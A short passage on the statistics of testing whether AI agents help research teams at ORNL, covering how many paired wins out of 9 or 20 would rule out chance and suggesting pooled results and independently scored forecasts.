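Comparing one team that has AI agents with one that doesn't would prove very little, because the team with agents would win about half the time even if AI made no difference. If each of ORNL's nine projects ran one such pair, the teams with agents would have to win at least eight before chance became an unlikely explanation. A result that lopsided, in either direction, happens by luck only about 4% of the time. With 20 pairs, 15 wins would be enough, so ORNL would do better to pool its results with those of some of the 32 projects it contributes to. The soil and river teams could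 register their long-range forecasts during the nine-month grants and have someone else score them later.
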